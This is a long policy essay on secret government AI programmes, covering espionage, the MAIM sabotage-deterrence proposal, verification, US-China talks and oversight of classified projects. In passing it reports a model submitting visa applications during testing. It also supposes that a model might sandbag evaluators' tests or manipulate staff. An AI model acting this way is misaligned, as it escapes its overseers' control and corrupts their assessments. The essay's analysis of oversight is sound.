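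In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. He was a CIA officer until 2014, and his article appeared in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, though the views are his own. One of his reasons is that anyone can now buy commercial satellite pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, so good pictures no longer give one government much advantage over another. The advantage now comes from information only people can supply, such as data on computers with no outside connection and the intentions of foreign leaders. A covert AI programme would probably keep its model on such computers, and might never write down its real purpose.

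AI researchers may also be unusually willing to talk. Intelligence recruiters traditionally use money, ideology, ego or blackmail. Mulligan adds that many people in AI have mixed feelings about their work, and suggests that American recruiters tell the most worried that only the United States can make sure AI is developed carefully. A Chinese recruiter could presumably make the opposite appeal to an American who distrusts Washington. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, passed secrets to the Soviet Union partly because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb.

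An intelligence service with good sources can still fail to understand what they provide. Mulligan doubts that most CIA officers would recognise valuable technical information about AI if they saw it. Officers also have to meet their sources in cities full of cameras, and AI can search the recordings for suspicious patterns of movement.

Some sources also lie. A foreign official with a plausible job title could use a language model to invent a steady supply of secrets and forge documents and photographs to support them. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied heavily on a defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile germ-weapons laboratories. A fabricator might find it easier to describe an imaginary Chinese AI programme convincingly than Curveball's laboratories, because he could take the technical details from published papers.

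Breaking into computers is easier, at least at companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that spying on most companies' AI projects requires only a flaw, unknown to the maker, in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. If they are right, an American programme in a company's data centre could be hidden from the American public but not from Beijing. A closed government network would be much harder to enter, though not impossible. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's centrifuges, reached machines at Natanz that had no internet connection.

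American agencies probably find China harder to penetrate than Chinese agencies find the United States. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources there between 2010 and 2012. Nobody outside the American agencies knows how far they have recovered.

### When a service would publish what it found

An intelligence service that discovers a foreign programme has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the discovery can win allies, justify sanctions or embarrass the other government into stopping. But it may also show that government where its leak is, and the service could lose a source it took years to recruit.

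President Kennedy learned in October 1962 that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and announced it six days later. He needed support for a blockade of the island, and the pictures came from spy planes that Moscow already knew about. By contrast, American officials watched Iran's enrichment site at Fordow for several years before they said anything publicly. A state can also tell another government privately. In 1977 the Soviet Union found that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. It told Washington, which had much more influence over South Africa, and the test did not take place.

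A state that discovered a secret AI programme would have fewer reasons to publicise it than if it had discovered a secret nuclear programme in Iran. Iran had obligations to international inspectors, but no treaty forbids a government from training a large model in secret. The US government might still publicise a Chinese programme to win support for tighter chip controls, and officials have already told reporters about the banned chips they believe DeepSeek has. The US government would have good reasons to stay silent if it was still getting information from its source, planning to sabotage the project, or running a similar project itself. It seems most likely that unnamed officials would disclose part of what they knew, describing the chips but not how they found out about them.

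### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on rivals finding out. Its inventors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue:

1. A state that was alone in having superintelligence might dominate every other state, or might lose control of the system.
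2. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they will try to stop any project that seems likely to succeed.
3. They will be able to, because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and sabotage.
4. A government that understands this will expect to lose its project, and so will not try to get ahead of everyone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks. Rivals could start with ordinary spying, then move to covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with the training data or hackers make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the victim might blame bad luck. Rivals could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, then missiles, and finally threats to things unconnected with AI. They say burying a data centre would not solve the problem, because a buried one could take three to five times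 as long to build and rivals could sabotage the construction.

The third step assumes that rivals know the project exists. When Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the congressional commission's "Manhattan Project" for AI, they imagine a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily observe. They are probably right about such a compound, but a secret contract for part of an ordinary commercial data centre would be harder to detect.

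A government that thinks it might escape notice may take the chance. Let q be the chance that rivals both find the project and stop it, G the gain from success and L the loss if they stop it. The project looks worthwhile if:

(1 − q) × G > q × L

If G is ten times L, only a q above 91 per cent will deter a government from pursuing the project. A rival with a 50 per cent chance of finding the project cannot raise q above 50 per cent, however good its saboteurs are. To deter the project at those odds, the rival would have to make L at least as large as G by threatening something much worse than sabotage, such as war. Few governments would believe a threat of war over a project that nobody can prove exists.

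The threat of sabotage may do little to deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that halts its programme voluntarily loses it just as surely as one whose rivals sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat would still be useful because a determined state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less alarming methods.

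Deterrence also conflicts with keeping spies hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but a government that tells its rival "we have seen your project" helps the rival find the spy.

### The observability objection

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold challenges the assumption in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Arnold expects two kinds of mistake. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, think it was trying to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a powerful new model design and let China win.

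He gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much. A breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to report it in time. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, many of them at more than one site, and a foreign intelligence service would have to watch them all. Either government could also spread false information to seem further behind than it was. Spying may also cause a crisis, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the underlying work.

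Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. But DeepSeek had not really concealed R1, since it had released a preview in November 2024 and a technical report on the underlying model in December. If American intelligence missed R1 even though this information was on the public internet, that gives little confidence that it would find a programme the Chinese state was trying to hide.

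Others share Arnold's doubts. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts that states will respond, but says that the proposal's red lines (the developments that would provoke sabotage) are unclear and impossible to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, but it does not show that MAIM would work. If governments prepare to attack based on what their spies report, a wrong report becomes more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that governments will prepare to attack anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings and inspections first.

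Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with the critics about how fast AI could advance. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Even a year would be of little use to a government that did not know the research had begun.

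They argue that vague red lines can help. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. But that uncertainty is deliberate, since Washington can decide what it would tolerate and keep the answer to itself. Uncertainty about whether China has a secret programme is different because Washington cannot resolve it simply by choosing to.

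### Racing against a project that may not exist

Fear of a hidden project can drive a race even if there is no such project. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because its leaders thought Germany might get a bomb first. By late 1944, captured papers showed that the Germans were far from building one. The work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

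In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, with the help of pictures from the Corona satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect something similar if governments agree to pause AI without a way to check compliance. Each government would keep developing AI for fear that the others were doing so in secret. Arnold describes a worse version, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first.

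Officials may have reason to race against a hidden project even if they think it unlikely to exist. If they believe that ignoring a real project would be twenty times as bad as racing against an imaginary one, they should race when they put the chance of a hidden project above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Suppose they start at 10 per cent and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 30 per cent chance of finding a real project, their estimate falls only to 7 per cent, so they race. If it had an 80 per cent chance, their estimate falls to 2 per cent, and they can hold back. The figures are invented, but they show why a government with no hidden project might want its rival's inspectors to be competent.

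Uncertainty can also make governments more cautious. A government planning a secret project cannot rule out a rival's spy inside it, and may not want to risk $16 billion on a data centre that a saboteur could ruin. A government that suspects its rival is ahead may be careful not to provoke it.

Saddam Hussein's experience suggests that the effect of uncertainty depends on who is uncertain. He had given up Iraq's banned weapons, but he told his American interrogators after his capture that he had wanted Iran to think he might still have them. Iran did not attack, but the United States invaded, partly because its intelligence agencies thought he had them. Ambiguity may deter a country that fears retaliation and provoke one that thinks it can strike with little risk. Covert sabotage of an AI project would be fairly cheap and hard to trace, so a government that suspected a secret programme might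 well try it before it had proof.

### Six layers of verification

Governments could reduce the uncertainty by letting each other check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of verification for an agreement on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that owners had used their declared computing as they said, and that nobody was doing undeclared work at known or hidden data centres.

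| Layer | How it works | Use against a hidden site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they have run | Limited, unless the hidden chips have the features and inspectors can get the records | Unsolved security problems; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | None directly | The best versions need new hardware |
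| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors check that declared work accounts for the computing a site could do | None directly | Needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Good, if someone who knows is willing to talk | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Good, if they reach someone who knows | Staff who lie well |
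| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Good, if they have access | Hard to show the evidence to others |

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any one layer could by itself verify compliance, including that there are no hidden sites. For the technical layers, this would require a reliable way to account for every chip, since a power meter measures only the building it is in. The layers based on people could in principle find any kind of violation.

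If one technical layer fails at a declared site, the others still provide some protection. Someone who forged the chips' records would also have to evade detection by the network taps and power meters. Detection of hidden sites has less backup, because the layers that rely on people could fail together. A government that frightened its staff into silence would weaken the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and make it harder for foreign spies to recruit. Inspectors would then depend on intercepts and hacking, supplemented by satellite pictures and public records, which Baker and colleagues regard as less robust.

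The technical layers are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get round them until engineers have done much more research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would need less preparation, but the two governments would still have to agree to them. National intelligence is the only layer that a government can use without the other's consent, so for now governments have to rely mainly on it.

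### What outsiders can see of China

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about Chinese AI. The military has published thousands of procurement documents, satellites can photograph the data centres, and many companies release their models for anyone to download. But outsiders can test only the models that companies release. Chinese companies must help the government when it asks, and their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, according to AI Frontiers.

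Tighter US restrictions on advanced chips should leave China with less computing, but they may also leave Washington knowing less about how China uses what it has. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the computing available to China is on foreign chips that Chinese customers rent remotely. The owners of those chips can see how much each customer uses, even if they do not always know who the customer really is. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

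*China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article by the staff of the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes three ways Beijing might respond when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Beijing could allow the company to release the model freely, let ministries and trusted companies use it first, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries.

In the third story, new rules require companies to give the state exclusive access to every major update. Z.ai submits GLM 6, a model invented for the story, and officials recognise its value within two days. They install the full version in government departments, including defence, while Z.ai releases a weakened one. The state also persuades other companies to give Z.ai some of their computing power. Parts of the arrangement leak to Reuters, but nobody can prove that the model is special. Cyberattacks against countries with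 weak defences then increase.

The weakened release would be especially hard for foreign analysts to detect. Z.ai would keep publishing models, so an observer looking for a sudden silence like the one Flerov noticed in physics journals would not find one. The company and its models would be public, and the secret would be how much better the government's version was.

Four of ChinaTalk's staff put the chance of this third outcome at 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent. Irene Zhang, who chose 45 per cent, points out that China kept its early work on nuclear weapons and satellites highly classified, and built secret industrial cities in remote western regions under Mao. She thinks a model is easier to hide than a factory, especially when so many companies are training their own. Jordan Schneider, who chose 15 per cent, replies that Xi Jinping has learned not to rely on the state for technological breakthroughs.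 Another colleague notes that the powerful Kimi K3 model had just come out with no sign of close official scrutiny.

Zhang accepts that Beijing may hesitate to let China's leading AI researchers into secret projects, because they are a small, close group and many have worked abroad. She therefore imagines the government absorbing part of an existing company instead of building a laboratory from scratch.

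In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of 2026. If nobody has released one by then, he may have been too optimistic, but foreign analysts will also have to consider whether the government is withholding one.

### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have announced no plans to declare or inspect data centres. They held their first dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*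 (2026) reports.

They have since added some broad promises. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that a human must be involved in launching any major military operation. The two sides set the next round of dialogue for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

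None of these measures would require either government to reveal a secret programme. The two governments can exchange testing methods without mentioning their secret models. The promise about military operations limits how they use AI but not what they build, and neither can easily check whether the other is keeping it.

The incident channel might reveal more. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that either side might use it if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. If the agent belonged to a classified programme, its government would have to choose between warning the other country and keeping the programme secret.

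Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that current relations allow.

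## What secrecy does to oversight and safety

A government can warn a rival about an AI accident only if its own officials know about it. They are less likely to find out in a secret programme, where few people know enough to report a danger and outsiders cannot look for one. Supporters of secrecy accept this risk because they think spies would soon steal anything built in the open.

### The case for secrecy

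Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security, makes this argument at length in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The report draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers and former government hackers. Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Company insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that their laboratory was the leading Chinese one, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

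American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies do, so Beijing may learn of a company's advance before Washington does. Harris and Harris say that until someone secures the laboratories, the United States has no lead to lose. They want the country to prepare a highly secure data centre of about a gigawatt and to combine any national project with operations to disrupt similar projects abroad.

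Secrecy might also slow the spread of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Once a model with such abilities is stolen, nobody can recall the copy. Secrecy protects operations too, since an agency that explained how its model had broken into an enemy's network would soon lose its access.

Readers cannot check much of Gladstone's evidence because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the public version has passages blacked out, with the length of each gap randomised. But some of the theft is on the public record, including the case of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

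Critics can accept all of this and still object that it mostly supports tighter security. A government could guard the weights, vet the staff and disconnect the data centre from the internet while admitting that the programme exists. It could also publish some test results, because learning that a model passed a hacking test would not give a spy the model itself.

Supporters of secrecy would reply that disclosing results also helps rivals. Beijing could learn from an announcement by Washington which research to copy, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's. This is a good reason to hide methods, and sometimes capabilities, but not to hide an accident or a lack of independent testing.

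Secrecy about operations can also put the public at risk. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years in order to exploit it. Somebody stole the agency's tool for doing so and published it in April 2017, and within a month attackers had used it in WannaCry, a worldwide attack that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix that March, but many organisations had not installed it. The owners of an AI model that found thousands of such flaws would have to decide, for each one, whether to report it or keep it secret for their own use.

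### The case against

Once a company releases a model, thousands of people who have no stake in its success start looking for faults. Only the project's staff and the few outsiders they admit can look for faults in a secret model. The staff may be excellent, but they have deadlines, and their careers depend on the project.

Secrecy can also hide accidents for reasons that have little to do with security. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, but the air force refused to hand over its accident report, saying that it would reveal military secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1953 without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described an engine fire and the air force's failure to fit heat shields, and contained almost nothing about the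 secret equipment.

Insiders who disagree with a secret programme can appeal only to others who know about it. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. The petition went through official channels, and Truman appears not to have seen it before the bombing of Hiroshima. The signatories could not appeal to the public, because the public did not know the bomb existed.

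The last objection is that a secret programme could give a few people great power without anyone else knowing. Harris and Harris share this worry, and propose controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, so a copy of that system would stop a rogue officer but not a president.

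Supporters can answer that secret work is sometimes very safe. The US Navy has run reactors in submarines since the 1950s and, by its own account, has never had a reactor accident. Much of the technology is classified, but the office in charge has its own experts and the authority to overrule other officers on safety.

AI is harder to make safe because the science is less settled. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that American regulators expect the designers of a civilian reactor to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a comparable case for an AI model much more advanced than today's. The navy's record shows that a secret programme can be safe when its engineers understand the machine, but engineers only partly understand AI.

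### Who may lawfully know

Federal law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress and wait thirty days before starting a special access programme, and to report on its programmes every year. If the defence secretary waives the normal reporting, the details go only to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee, about a dozen people at most.

Intelligence agencies have a separate duty to keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". For a covert action, meaning a secret operation to influence events abroad, the president can limit notice to the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the two committees, eight people in all. Training a model is not in itself a covert action, so this exception should not cover it, but it might cover using the model to sabotage a Chinese data centre.

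A briefing is of little use to a politician who cannot discuss it with an expert. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. He then wrote to Vice-President Cheney by hand, because he was not allowed to involve his staff. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme, which continued. A senator briefed on a waived AI programme would be in much the same position, with a harder technical question to answer.

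Inspectors general, who audit agencies from the inside, have more time and can demand records. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, they may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health and safety, which could cover a dangerous AI model. But the defence secretary can stop an audit of sensitive intelligence or operational matters for national security reasons, as long as he explains the decision to Congress. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's.

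Courts can act only if somebody sues. In February 2013, four months before Snowden's documents appeared, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an NSA surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency was likely to intercept their messages. Someone harmed by a secret AI programme would first have to find out that it existed, and the government could then claim that the evidence was a state secret, as it did after the B-29 crash.

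Few of these overseers could judge the risks of an AI model themselves. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it independent scientific advice. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that inspectors general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits public spending for Congress, have the deep expertise needed, partly because few people know both AI and auditing.

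They could borrow experts from the government's main AI testing office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the office receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. A secret data centre with 500,000 H100-equivalents would cost about 1,600 times the office's annual budget.

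Lawful overseers could probably find out whether a secret AI programme was wasting money or breaking surveillance law, since auditors and lawyers know how to investigate both. They would have much more trouble deciding whether its model was safe, and would have to rely on the people who built it to judge that.

### Which rules apply

Most published AI rules exempt national security or apply only to companies.

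| Rule | Would it cover a classified government model? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, if the system is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Defence: no. Other national security work: only if a state chooses |
| US presidential directives | Yes, but a president can change them |
| California's SB 53 | No, though it covers companies that supply the government |
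| White House accord of September 2026 | No. It contains voluntary promises by six companies |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Only if the company built the model and applies its framework to it |

The European exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who runs it, so it can cover private contractors too. The AI Act still applies to a system that a company sells to both hospitals and an army. The Council of Europe's convention, which the United States signed in 2024, requires exempted security work to respect human rights law and democratic institutions, but it provides no way for outsiders to inspect that work.

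American directives cover secret programmes more directly. In October 2024 President Biden told national security agencies to assess and list their riskiest uses of AI, and banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. In a June 2026 memo, President Trump pushed the agencies to move faster. A president can rewrite such directives without asking Congress, and can classify the new version.

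California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect national security. A state also cannot directly regulate a federal agency. The public might therefore learn something from SB 53 about a company's work before the government takes it over, but much less afterwards.

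The September accord concerns companies' conduct. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to AP, the administration has not said how it will check compliance. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House events but promised no legislation.

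Companies' safety frameworks generally list the dangerous abilities that would make them add safeguards or stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but AP notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. If a project became classified, the evaluators would also need security clearances, and the government would decide who got them.

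### Whether a supplier can act as a check

A company that supplies a model knows it better than its customers do, and can set limits on how they use it. Anthropic tried to do this with the Pentagon, seeking contract terms that restricted the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed "all lawful purposes", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

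Both positions have merit. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a company that can veto a lawful military operation has power that normally belongs to elected officials. But Congress has passed few laws about AI, so "lawful" may permit a great deal, and the agencies' own lawyers interpret the law in secret.

In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to exclude its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic challenged both decisions, and in August a court in California ruled for the company on one, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one.

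The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might do so, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The appeals judges therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. They asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable.

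Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the court's majority. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge, unlike the majority, thought the law required malicious intent.

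The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the classified version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other companies' models by 10 September, according to Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, who said military users liked the replacements. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the speed of the change suggests that Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon little more than months of inconvenience. The NSA's special permission to keep using Mythos suggests that a supplier has more influence when nobody else sells anything as good.

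A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In secret work, this may be more useful than a contract, because the company can't enforce a contract without finding out what its customer is doing, and it may be unable to do that on a classified network. A trained refusal still works when nobody at the company knows about the request. But under the appeals court's ruling, the Pentagon can treat such limits as a reason to exclude a supplier. A government with its own copy of the weights could also try to remove the refusals by further training.

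The public heard about this dispute because Anthropic was free to complain publicly. A supplier to an unacknowledged programme could refuse to continue but could not explain its reasons to the press.

### Secret safety measures

In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary early review of new AI models. By August, officials had finished writing the rules for it but decided to show them only to the participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says the rules were expected to cover confidentiality, computer security and protection against untrustworthy insiders. Trump's order does not require officials to publish the rules.

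The White House did not explain its decision. Officials may have feared that developers would train their models to pass a published test, or that the details would help hackers. Both are reasonable grounds for hiding test questions, but neither explains why the public cannot know who runs the review or what happens to a model that fails.

Companies outside the meetings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) feared that officials were quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. The review also leaves out open models, which anyone can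 download, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

A columnist at Semafor pointed out that governments do not use secret tests to approve medicines or cars. But he suspected that officials had little to hide yet, because the science of testing AI was about as advanced as aircraft safety was in the 1920s. If he is right, secrecy will slow progress in testing, since outside scientists cannot correct bad tests they cannot see.

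*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". That same month, Congress started asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the office had agreements to test models from five companies before release.

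In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. AP's sources said the White House had informally asked staff to report to one of its offices. Some people think the move could bring the testers more influence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy.

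AI companies now face stricter reporting requirements. In October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted twenty visa applications through a public website during testing. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that all AI companies must report and fix security incidents, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The statement mentioned no penalties. Jay Clayton leads the force and is also the director of national intelligence, so the official who collects companies' incident reports also oversees the agencies most likely to run a secret programme.

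These measures mostly concern commercial models, so they are only indirect evidence of how officials would run a secret state programme. But they show the administration was willing to keep safety rules secret even for products that millions of people would soon use.

### Oversight that keeps details secret

A government could let some people check a secret programme without making it public. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts and designed safeguards for a single AGI project under direct US government control, though she took no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. Most of her safeguards could work in a classified project.

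**Cleared independent evaluators.** Outsiders with security clearances could test a model and read its developers' safety evidence. They would be good at catching weak tests and dangerous abilities that the staff had missed or played down. However, they could not examine a project they did not know about, and a model might deliberately perform badly in their tests. They would also depend on the government for their clearances, and American courts rarely overturn a decision to refuse or withdraw one. Jason, a group of cleared academics that has advised the US government since about 1960, nearly closed in 2019 after the Pentagon ended its contract.

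Hastings-Woodhouse would give the final decision to a civilian board of technical experts, which would get its legal powers from Congress. Its members would vote before the project started a major training run, began the next stage of training, used the model internally or gave it new permissions. The most serious decisions would need more than a simple majority. By contrast, the existing board for nuclear weapons facilities can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject.

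A binding vote by the board would stop managers from ignoring an inconvenient warning, but the board might not recognise the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A president who thought China was about to win might also pressure the board's members or replace them.

**Compulsory escalation of warnings.** Technical staff would have to report to the board, the executive branch and the project's auditors at regular intervals. They would also have to report whenever they increased a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) by a set amount, or whenever the model showed an ability on an agreed list. They would have to report a danger well before it was serious enough to stop the project. This would catch bad news that a manager would rather keep from his superiors.

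Urgent reports could go through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies set up in 1959 to send warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster messages would not help if nobody recognised the danger, or if it was missing from the list.

**Protected dissent.** Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for technical disagreements, in which three people, preferably from outside the complainant's chain of command, review the dispute. A representative could argue the case to keep the complainant anonymous. The process would catch disagreements between experts that a list of dangerous abilities would miss. It works less well in a compartment of twelve people, where everyone could guess who had complained. The Office of Special Counsel,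 a federal agency that protects whistleblowers, says nobody has tested whether the law protects people who use such channels.

She would also let any technical staff member halt a training run at once, though extending the halt would require increasingly senior approval. One designated person would carry out the order and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

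Giving staff the power to halt training would probably delay the project only slightly, even if nervous employees or saboteurs sometimes stopped work unnecessarily. If 300 staff each had a 2 per cent chance per year of ordering an unnecessary six-hour halt, the project would lose about 36 hours a year, or 0.4 per cent of its time. Even a loss ten times larger would be worth accepting to stop one dangerous run. But the power to halt training would not prevent officials from misusing a model that had already finished training.

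**Publishing totals.** Each year, the government could publish how many classified models it trained above a certain size, how many were independently tested, and how many serious accidents occurred. It already publishes intelligence budgets and surveillance statistics as totals. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries of the serious AI incidents that companies report to it. Totals for secret government work would let the public notice a sudden increase in accidents or a year without independent testing.

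Accurate totals can still mislead. The government reported making about 200 applications to a secret court for business records in 2012, but readers could not tell from that figure that a single order could cover the call records of millions of people. A report of "one classified model, no accidents" could be just as uninformative, unless someone outside the programme had checked what officials counted as an accident.
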